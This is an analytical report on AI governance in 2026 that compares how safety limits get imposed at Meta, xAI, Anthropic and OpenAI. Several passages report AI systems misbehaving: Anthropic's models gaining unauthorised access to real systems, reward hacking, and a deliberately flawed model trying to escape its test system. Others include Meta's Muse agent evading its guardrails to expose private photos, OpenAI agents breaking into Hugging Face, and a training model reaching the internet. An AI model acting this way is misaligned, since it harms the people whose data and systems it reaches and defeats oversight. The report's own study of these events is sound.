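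Eleven of the twelve people Meta nominated as directors in 2026 count as independent, though they need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats. The board argues that Meta's share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. This could help a safety team that wants Meta to give up revenue from a risky feature. Meta can easily afford to lose such revenue, since it made $83 billion in operating profit in 2025.

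Musk controlled xAI before SpaceX bought it and still does, so an xAI employee with a safety objection has the same final person to appeal to as before. xAI acquired his social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* put xAI's value in the second deal at $250 billion. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both purchases as transactions between companies under common control.

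When SpaceX applied in May 2026 to sell shares to the public, Musk held 85.1 per cent of its votes (investingLive, 2026). He would still have roughly 82.4 per cent after the sale, according to the amended filing (Fortune, 2026). Investors who objected to the arrangement estimated that he would have 79 per cent of the votes with 42 per cent of the equity (Fortune, 2026).

| | Zuckerberg at Meta | Musk at SpaceX, which owns xAI |
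|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 60.8% | About 82% after the public offering |
| Share of capital | About 13.5% | About 42%, by the investors' estimate |
| Votes relative to capital | About 4.5 times | About 2 times |
| Who can remove him as chief executive | The board, which he elects | Only the holders of Class B shares, and he has most of those |

Musk is harder to remove than Zuckerberg. Meta's directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, though he could then replace them, while SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk at all.

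Zuckerberg's ratio is higher only because he owns less of his company. If a bad product cost each company $10 billion in value, Zuckerberg would lose about $1.35 billion and Musk about $4.2 billion. Musk therefore has a stronger financial reason to avoid a costly scandal.

Musk has also depended more on other people's money. According to Fortune, more than three-quarters of the roughly $80 billion that SpaceX hoped to raise was already committed, much of it to repaying debts, including some owed to xAI's investors. Lenders can refuse to lend to Musk again, though they can't vote him out.

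### Companion chatbots and minors

Meta released AI companions, chatbots that play a character and can act as a friend or partner, in early 2024. Outsiders know about the argument over them mainly from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who accused Meta of failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. His office obtained internal emails and messages, some of which became public on 26 January 2026. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report, describes them.

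Staff disagreed about several different limits, and the documents attribute a different position to Zuckerberg on each.

One dispute was over whether adults should be able to create romantic characters who were under 18. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors". Zuckerberg seems to have sided with them. In a February message, an employee whose name is redacted in the court papers relayed Zuckerberg's view that adults shouldn't be able to use underage characters for romance.

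According to the same message, Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenage users. This left open what a 16-year-old could do, and how far a romantic conversation could go before it became explicit. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to explain its approach through "general principles of choice and non-censorship", and to let adults have "racier" conversations.

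Staff had also asked for parental controls. In March, one employee told another that they had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI unit had refused, "stating Mark decision". The two also discussed romance chatbots that would be open to users under 18.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. He worried that teenagers could end up using the product mainly for sexual interactions, and asked in an email whether Meta really wanted the product to be known for that.

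Torrez's office alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and refused to impose reasonable guardrails. The documents cited in the filing support this most strongly on parental controls and least on underage characters. None is a message or memo by Zuckerberg himself, so the evidence about his views is second-hand.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". He said even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage romantic characters. This describes the February message fairly but doesn't address the complaint about parental controls.

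Even if the unit's leaders misreported what Zuckerberg wanted, the phrase "Mark decision" shows how a manager can end an argument by citing the one person everyone knows can settle it. An employee who doubted the claim would have had to ask Zuckerberg, which few people in a company of that size can easily do. The generative AI unit may therefore have had considerable authority over the decision because it could cite Zuckerberg, who might have spent only a few minutes on it.

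Zuckerberg's approval of a limit also did not guarantee that anyone would carry it out. In April 2025, more than a year after the message about underage characters, the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters and would engage in sexual roleplay with users of any age. The employee may have misunderstood Zuckerberg, Zuckerberg may have changed his mind, or he may have given the order without the product unit ever building the filters.

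In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's official chatbot guidelines called it "acceptable" to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation. Meta said the document was in error and that it was changing its policies. If so, the staff who wrote the guidelines had not taken in an instruction their chief executive had reportedly given 18 months earlier. His 61 per cent of the votes does not help him find out what staff write in such documents.

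Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions altogether in January 2026, until a new version was ready. By then Congress had reacted angrily to the press reports, and the New Mexico trial was due to start on 2 February. Meta acted about two years after the launch, while OpenAI dropped its adult mode before any customer had used it.

The jury considered the state's claims under its Unfair Practices Act, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Quartz reported that the jury found Meta had violated the law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The lawsuit covered child safety on Meta's platforms generally, so the verdict doesn't confirm the state's account of who overruled whom in the chatbot dispute.

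### Why Muse waited

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel for its users. Meta also uses the name Muse for its models, and some coverage, including ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), mistakenly called the delayed agent a model. Vishal Shah, the vice president of AI products, said Meta had put off the release in April to make Muse more secure, according to NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, another Reuters report.

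Zuckerberg cited the delay in a 15 September post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces in full. He wrote that Meta had waited several months to work on safety and security because it was "clearly the right thing for people and for us", and that it had not first asked its competitors to do the same. He argued that the industry doesn't need to slow down together because each company can slow down when it needs to. This argument gave him a reason to present the delay as a safety decision, even if Muse had also been unreliable or unfinished in April.

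Meta's ownership barely changed between 2024 and 2026, so it can't explain why Zuckerberg reportedly refused parental controls and then accepted a long delay to his most important new product. Several other things did change.

A safety team asking for better security in Muse would have been asking for something the product unit also needed, because people won't connect their email and bank accounts to an agent they don't trust, as Zuckerberg pointed out in his post. But the staff who wanted parental controls on companion chatbots were asking the product unit to accept fewer users. If Clegg was right about how teenagers would use the chatbots, effective limits would have removed much of what attracted them.

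Zuckerberg also seems to have thought about the two limits differently. The 2024 meeting summary classed restrictions on sexual conversation as censorship, a term that wouldn't fit stopping an agent from leaking a user's photographs. A founder who controls the company can act on both opinions.

Outside pressure had grown in the meantime. When staff asked for parental controls, no journalist had reported on the chatbots and no jury had found against Meta. The jury trial ended on 24 March 2026, and Meta postponed Muse in April. In his post, Zuckerberg called liability a strong incentive for AI companies to prevent harm. There is no direct evidence that the verdict affected the Muse decision, and the timing could be a coincidence.

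There is also no sign that Zuckerberg had to overrule anyone. The public accounts of the delay come from him and from Shah, the product executive most likely to have opposed it. Neither mentioned a safety team that asked for more time or a product team that resisted. The delay shows that Meta is able to wait, but it doesn't establish that its safety staff can require it to.

Their influence looks weaker at the end of the delay. Shah said Muse had met Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security and privacy, but in the week of the launch, employees testing it reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission. In one case, it got around its guardrails and exposed an employee's private iCloud photos. Testing also went well at times, and one employee said Muse had been invaluable on their honeymoon.

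According to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions after the launch. Employees described receiving bank balances that weren't theirs and reminders about private messages in apps they didn't remember connecting. Meta called these "isolated incidents" and said that in many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts, Muse had hallucinated the information, which would be less serious than leaking it. But Reuters, working with two other organisations, reproduced the agent's access to messages in the Signal app. By then people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times.

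### Grok's "Spicy" mode

xAI's chatbot, Grok, can generate images, and a setting called "Spicy" makes it less restrained. SpaceX told prospective investors in June 2026 that such modes give users "greater flexibility and control". This resembles the reasoning attributed to Zuckerberg in 2024, and Sam Altman's case for adult mode at OpenAI. SpaceX also acknowledged that the modes carry heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

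Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so a warning alone doesn't show that the leadership thought a problem was serious. In this case, regulators and police in the United States and elsewhere were already investigating allegations that people had used the company's AI to create explicit images of others without their consent, and content that presented children in sexualised contexts. Private plaintiffs had filed proposed class actions. In February 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a large inquiry into Grok's handling of Europeans' personal data on X, including children's.

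SpaceX described these modes in the present tense, so it was still offering them months after the inquiries began. Musk could have withdrawn them at any time without asking anyone. xAI may have restricted them, though, because a mode can keep its name while its filters become much stricter.

SpaceX's disclosure doesn't identify who approved Spicy mode, or whether anyone on xAI's safety staff opposed it. Bloomberg Government reported that SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained about staff turnover around the SpaceX purchase. SOC asked whether the turnover had reduced the value of xAI's assets, but didn't claim that people had left over safety. The Grok case is therefore much better evidence of how outsiders pressure a founder than of how he overrules his staff.

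Given xAI's low scores in Stelling and colleagues' rating, an employee who wanted to stop a feature would have had few written rules to cite and no senior officer whose job was to take up objections.

Musk's votes don't protect the company from the outsiders. A regulator can fine it or order changes to a feature, and SpaceX told investors that new rules might force it to modify, restrict or discontinue its less constrained modes. A government can also shut it out of a market. SpaceX said it had lost access to certain markets before, though it didn't specify whether this was because of Grok or X. Apple and Google can remove the company's apps from their stores if it breaks their content rules, which could quickly cut off many users, and advertisers can leave X.

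These threats mostly become credible after a product has caused harm. A safety team can object before launch, when the harm is easiest to prevent, but at a company like xAI it has no comparable threat to make.

### Whether control makes limits easier to impose

A founder who has secure control of his company and can replace his staff comes close to leading what Khan calls a potential developmental coalition. He should therefore find it easier than other chief executives to impose a safety limit. Meta held back Muse for about five months without any reported revolt by its investors. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, were seeking billions of dollars when they rushed to release o1.

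The same security leaves no one who can stop the founder from making a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he decides 30 per cent of safety disputes wrongly. A board with the power to reverse him would correct half of his mistakes but also wrongly reverse 10 per cent of his good decisions. The share of wrong decisions would fall to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 per cent. If he were wrong only 10 per cent of the time, the same board would raise the share to 14 per cent. In this example, the board reduces mistakes only if the founder is wrong in more than about 17 per cent of cases.

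A founder's mistakes also tend to be similar, because they come from the same beliefs. If Zuckerberg regards most limits on conversation as censorship, he will probably underrate the danger of several products, and a safety team that loses one argument about them can expect to lose the next. A new chief executive would normally give the team another chance, but the founders control Meta and xAI, so a safety team there has to persuade the founder or wait for someone outside the company to do so.

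Courts and regulators are an uneven substitute for a board. The $375 million that the New Mexico jury awarded equals about 40 hours of Meta's operating profit in 2025. Zuckerberg's share, in proportion to his stake, is about $50 million, which is unlikely to have worried him much. But more than 40 state attorneys general have sued Meta over child safety, according to Fortune (2026), and the company could have to pay much more if it loses many of these cases.

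Court orders to change a product would affect the founder's decisions more directly. New Mexico asked the judge to require Meta to link every child's account to a parent or guardian, according to Quartz. Meta replied that the state's demands would infringe parental rights and stifle free expression, and said it had already introduced many of the protections the state wanted. It also considered some demands technically impossible, such as detecting 99 per cent of new child sexual abuse material. The state also wanted a court-supervised monitor, whom Zuckerberg could not outvote or dismiss, to oversee Meta's progress on safety.

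## Anthropic: leaders who came from the safety side

The founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have warned about the dangers of AI for years. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the company has stated that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people. At Meta or xAI, a safety team may first have to convince the founder that a danger is real. If safety teams mostly lose disputes because their leaders don't believe them, they should do much better at Anthropic.

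### A group that left together

Anthropic's seven founders quit OpenAI in 2020 and started the company the following year. People usually describe them as having lost an argument over safety. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Reuters reported only that they had left and had at times diverged from other companies to advance their own vision of AI safety.

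In Hirschman's terms, Anthropic's founders chose exit (leaving OpenAI) over voice (arguing for change from within). Because they left together and could train models and raise money, they gained the power to settle disputes between safety and product themselves. They also became what Khan would call an excluded faction, able to hire people away from OpenAI.

Anthropic's leaders still had to choose between safety and speed. To study the most capable models, they had to build them, which required investors, customers and many chips. After working under someone else's priorities, they now had to decide how much of their own company's computing power should go to safety.

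### Who elects the directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep the directors to that purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which a special class of shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The five trustees come from AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

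Anthropic rearranged its shareholders' rights before listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. It now has five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | One vote per share; 49.9% of votes on general matters in total |
| F | A company made up of the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
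| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three of the other six to agree with him, while Mark Zuckerberg doesn't need anyone else's agreement at Meta.

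The trust can dismiss Amodei only through the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the other three directors supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. The trustees could replace any of the four who refused.

Critics have long doubted the trust because shareholders could change it. The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, holders of 75 per cent of certain votes could amend the trust's terms until November 2025, and a second way to amend them involved the founders and preferred shareholders. Longterm Wiki is compiled by software, so its account is weak evidence.

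Outside investors now have less power over the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's filing for investors, the blogger thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can still overrule it. He added that employees' votes on special matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

Anthropic's employees could help overrule the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to reverse their board's decision. This voting power protects the company against trustees who make a serious mistake, but it also makes the trust weakest when the founders and most of the staff agree on something that outsiders consider reckless, which is when an independent check would be most useful.

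A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that the trust might exist to let the leaders put safety before profit without shareholders having a claim against them. The listing documents fit this reading fairly well, because they warn investors that the company may make decisions that hurt its financial performance. An arrangement like this helps leaders who want to impose a safety limit but does little to compel leaders who don't.

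The founders' control will eventually end. If fewer than three of them remain at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would then matter much more. thezvi thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the two members of the board's new safety and risk committee are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

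### Amazon, Google and the bill for chips

Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Their Class N shares normally carry no votes, but a buyer outside the two companies would generally receive ordinary voting shares.

Google and Amazon also sell Anthropic computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, regardless of how much it uses. A safety limit that stopped a large training run would therefore leave the company paying for idle chips. The safety team could use some of them for its own experiments at little extra cost, but that wouldn't bring in revenue.

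Altogether, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a private share sale brought in roughly another $105 billion. The combined $237 billion would cover more than three years of these payments at next year's rate, ignoring other costs. But the remaining $658 billion is almost ten times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

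Anthropic can probably afford to delay a model by several months. The founders don't have to fear a shareholder vote, but they have promised suppliers more than the company can pay without growing. If it went several years without growth, it would have to raise much more money or renegotiate its contracts.

The listing also makes it easier for employees to leave. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, and most other restrictions end within 180 days. Safety researchers who have sold some shares can resign with less financial worry. So can the researchers who train the models, who would be much harder for the founders to replace.

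### What the scaling officer may decide

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The officer also reviews major contracts, interprets the policy, checks that the safety work has enough resources and receives reports of possible violations.

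OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend a delay, while Anthropic's officer approves the decision along with the chief executive. But Anthropic's policy has no rule for settling disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and it does not protect the officer from dismissal. An officer who refused to approve a release could end up relying on the board.

The board and the trust normally hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. But they have to approve the Risk Report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. An extra check is sensible here because a company under pressure from competitors will find that argument tempting. The requirement also gives the trustees a direct say in a particular decision, which they don't get from electing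 directors.

The trust has less power over the policy. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. These rules come from version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions by 8 July.

### The pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's best-known promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Safety staff could cite that promise without having to show that a pause's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

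Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, it said, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

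This argument depends on how much a pause would raise a competitor's chance of building the first extremely capable model, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if a less careful competitor builds that model first, 10 per cent if Anthropic does so without pausing, and 5 per cent if Anthropic pauses and still builds it first. If neither pauses and each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 15 per cent. If Anthropic pauses and the competitor's chance of being first rises to x, the risk is 5 + 15x per cent, so pausing reduces the risk if x is below two-thirds.

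So a company that accepts Anthropic's reasoning should still pause alone when it would lose only a little ground. Whether to pause also depends on how dangerous the company believes its competitors are. If a catastrophe were 40 per cent likely with the competitor in front, pausing would help only if x stayed below about 57 per cent. Leaders who overestimate their competitors' recklessness will therefore pause too rarely, and every company has some reason to think itself more careful than the others.

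Version 3.0 does keep some commitments to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
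- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the situation it says it fears. The company's leaders also judge which situation they are in, and according to the policy, they will often lack the information to be sure.

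A board member defended the new approach as more flexible than tying the company to the mast. In the Greek myth, Odysseus has himself tied to his ship's mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. A pledge to pause would similarly bind a company's leaders, who might find good reasons to continue when a pause became expensive. Giving up the pledge makes sense if Anthropic trusts its future leaders' judgement more than a rule it wrote in 2023, when it knew much less about the models.

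The change did Anthropic no immediate harm, but the company lost some credibility. It also removed a rule that might have helped safety staff most in a dispute with their own chief executive. No public account describes employees or trustees opposing the change before it took effect.

### The limits of spring and summer

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several limits the company imposed on its own units that year. Anthropic published the post on 31 August, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Some of the limits were responses to those incidents, but several had started months earlier.

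| Start | What Anthropic stopped or changed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| February | Discarded part of a training run for its Mythos Preview model | Three days of training |
| April | Froze changes to the environments it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| Early April | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features | Until early summer for most teams |
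| After the incidents | Paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| After the incidents | Paused higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some remained paused |

The February and April limits on training addressed reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task. Anthropic was producing environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring them) faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that models could game, and returned them to training only after repairs.

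To see how much this mattered, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test system, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training behaved much better, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This is fairly good evidence that the checks were useful, although the attacks were simulated and Anthropic ran the experiment itself.

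The reassignment of engineers was the clearest case of a safety limit imposed on a product unit. The security team directed the effort, which took priority over other work, including research. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, so 150 engineers were around 3 per cent of the company. Three months of their time would equal about 37 years of one person's work. Anthropic hasn't put a value on the features it delayed.

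Revenue still rose 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third. thezvi thought the company had struggled against OpenAI that summer, but he blamed unpopular models, restrictions on data and a strong competing product. There is no good evidence that Anthropic lost many customers because of the safety limits.

The pause in outside testing reduced danger but also delayed safety information, because outside evaluators could not examine unreleased models for cyber risks while it lasted.

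Anthropic's post doesn't mention anyone opposing these decisions, but that is weak evidence of agreement, since companies seldom describe their internal arguments. The product and research units did stand to gain from the limits, though. Better security protects the models from theft, and a model trained on broken tasks is likely to be worse at real ones. Meta's product unit had a similar reason to accept a delay to Muse. A request from the safety staff to give up a model that worked well and that customers wanted would have been a harder test of their influence at Anthropic.

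Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This is one small sign of resistance, or at least of carelessness. Anthropic's leaders wanted those environments out of training, but removing them depended on reviewers several levels below, who were handling a growing number of warnings.

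Other lapses show the same difficulty. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the company's August Risk Report, that the chats ran without the filters for eleven months. The earliest of the cyber incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that Anthropic did not begin reviewing its test records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's leaders had no reason to want these lapses. They may share the safety team's aims, but they still have to find out about problems and get people to fix them.

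### A resignation from the research unit

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, so he belonged to a research unit, not a safety team. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

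Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well. In his account, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company and argued that they would need extraordinary confidence that no better course was available to justify it.

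Coxon was writing about the race in general, but this also answers the February reasoning behind version 3.0, which took competitors' behaviour as given. Coxon thought their behaviour could change, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more feasible. He also warned that people were using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster.

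Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His resignation is therefore evidence of a disagreement over strategy, but it does not show that Anthropic's leaders overrode a particular safety objection.

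Employees had to stay six months before receiving any shares, so Coxon left with none. This makes a financial motive unlikely, but it also means he gave up less than a colleague with several years' worth of shares would have.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. At many companies, a senior employee would find it hard to agree publicly with someone who had just accused the leadership of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. Hubinger's reply suggests that safety staff there can speak fairly freely, but it doesn't show whether they can change what the company builds.

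### Wanting a limit for everyone

In July, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from staff at several AI companies that called for more coordination on the speed of development. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that he argued an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

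In its August post, Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, from pacing across the industry, which requires governments and competitors to coordinate. Anthropic has done some internal pacing and asks for industry-wide pacing. thezvi found that the listing documents commit Anthropic to letting evaluators work inside the company but treat the rest of the programme as work the whole industry must do together.

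In the earlier example, Anthropic could raise the risk of a catastrophe by pausing alone. If the competitor pauses too, the risk from its model falls to 10 per cent, from 20, and each company is equally likely to be first. The overall risk is then 7.5 per cent, half the risk when neither pauses. A chief executive who believes something like this can sincerely want everyone to pause but refuse to pause alone.

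Each company would also gain by pretending to pause while it carried on, so Anthropic wants a mechanism that others can verify. It wants the mechanism to be lawful too, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

A less generous explanation is that a company risks very little by calling for a limit that others will probably reject. Its leaders can look responsible and keep training models. If governments impose a limit, it may hurt smaller competitors more than it hurts the company. Amodei's essay fits either explanation, and so do the limits Anthropic adopted alone, since they were temporary and had practical benefits. We would learn more if the company gave up a significant lead for safety's sake, or refused a verifiable agreement that its competitors had accepted.

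The listing documents give some reason for doubt. As thezvi reads them, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. That is close to what Coxon resigned over. An employee who wanted to delay this work would be asking the founders to risk the company.

Anthropic's leaders already accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so safety staff who want a delay have to persuade them that waiting would make a catastrophe less likely, even if a competitor took the lead. This may be harder than persuading them of the danger, because leaders can answer every request for delay with a safety argument of their own. Mark Zuckerberg argued in September that each company can slow down when it needs to. Anthropic's leaders take the danger more seriously than he appears to, but by their own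 reasoning they have less freedom to slow down alone.

On the day of the listing, Amodei made a much stronger promise. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The February policy would let the company stop delaying once it lost its lead. Public shareholders couldn't outvote Amodei if he kept his promise in a close race. The trust could try to replace him through its directors if he broke it, but the founders and employees might be able to overrule the trust.

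## OpenAI, 2026: paused training, a shelved model and dismissed researchers

OpenAI paused training runs in 2026, and in September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model, because of safety concerns. These decisions restricted the research and product units, whose priorities had usually prevailed in 2024. In the same few months, OpenAI put its safety staff under a research executive and dismissed three safety researchers, who say it punished them for speaking out or working with outsiders.

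### The limits in order

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and the company began stopping work soon afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Moved its safety teams into the research organisation |
| After the intrusion | Stopped its most advanced models from running code or reaching the internet in research, and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
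| 7 August | Slowed work on a model called Astra because of its hacking ability |
| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical" and declared it safe enough to release |
| After 20 September | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |
| 28 September | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
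| Week of 28 September | Dismissed three safety researchers |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pauses. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, while researchers trained smaller models to see how they behaved. It resumed each kind of research only after checking that it could do so safely. OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has published no figure for either.

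OpenAI slowed Astra, which had nothing to do with the intrusion, because of test results. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. The research and product units would have had very little time to organise against that conclusion before it became public.

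After more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. The company still concluded its safeguards were good enough for a release, with the most advanced hacking abilities reserved at first for a small group of testers. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

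The September pause began after a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account, says the pause lasted 11 days, so it would have ended around 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, OpenAI listed Astra among the models it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, so a later release remains possible.

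### Rules that favour stopping

Some of OpenAI's new research rules changed how teams respond when they are unsure whether there is a problem. The company's monitoring system now alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

Suppose the system raises 200 such alerts, 10 of them are genuine, and staff can settle half of the genuine alerts and half of the false alarms in time. If work continued until someone proved a violation, 5 violations would continue. Under OpenAI's rule, staff stop those 5 but also interrupt 95 harmless runs. The rule is worthwhile if letting a violation continue is more than 19 times as bad as interrupting a harmless run.

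Uncertainty usually favours a launch, but under this rule it favours the people who want to stop, and they don't need the chief executive's agreement each time. However, the research team is one of the three that receive the alert, and a researcher who wants to finish an experiment has a reason to quickly declare the alert false.

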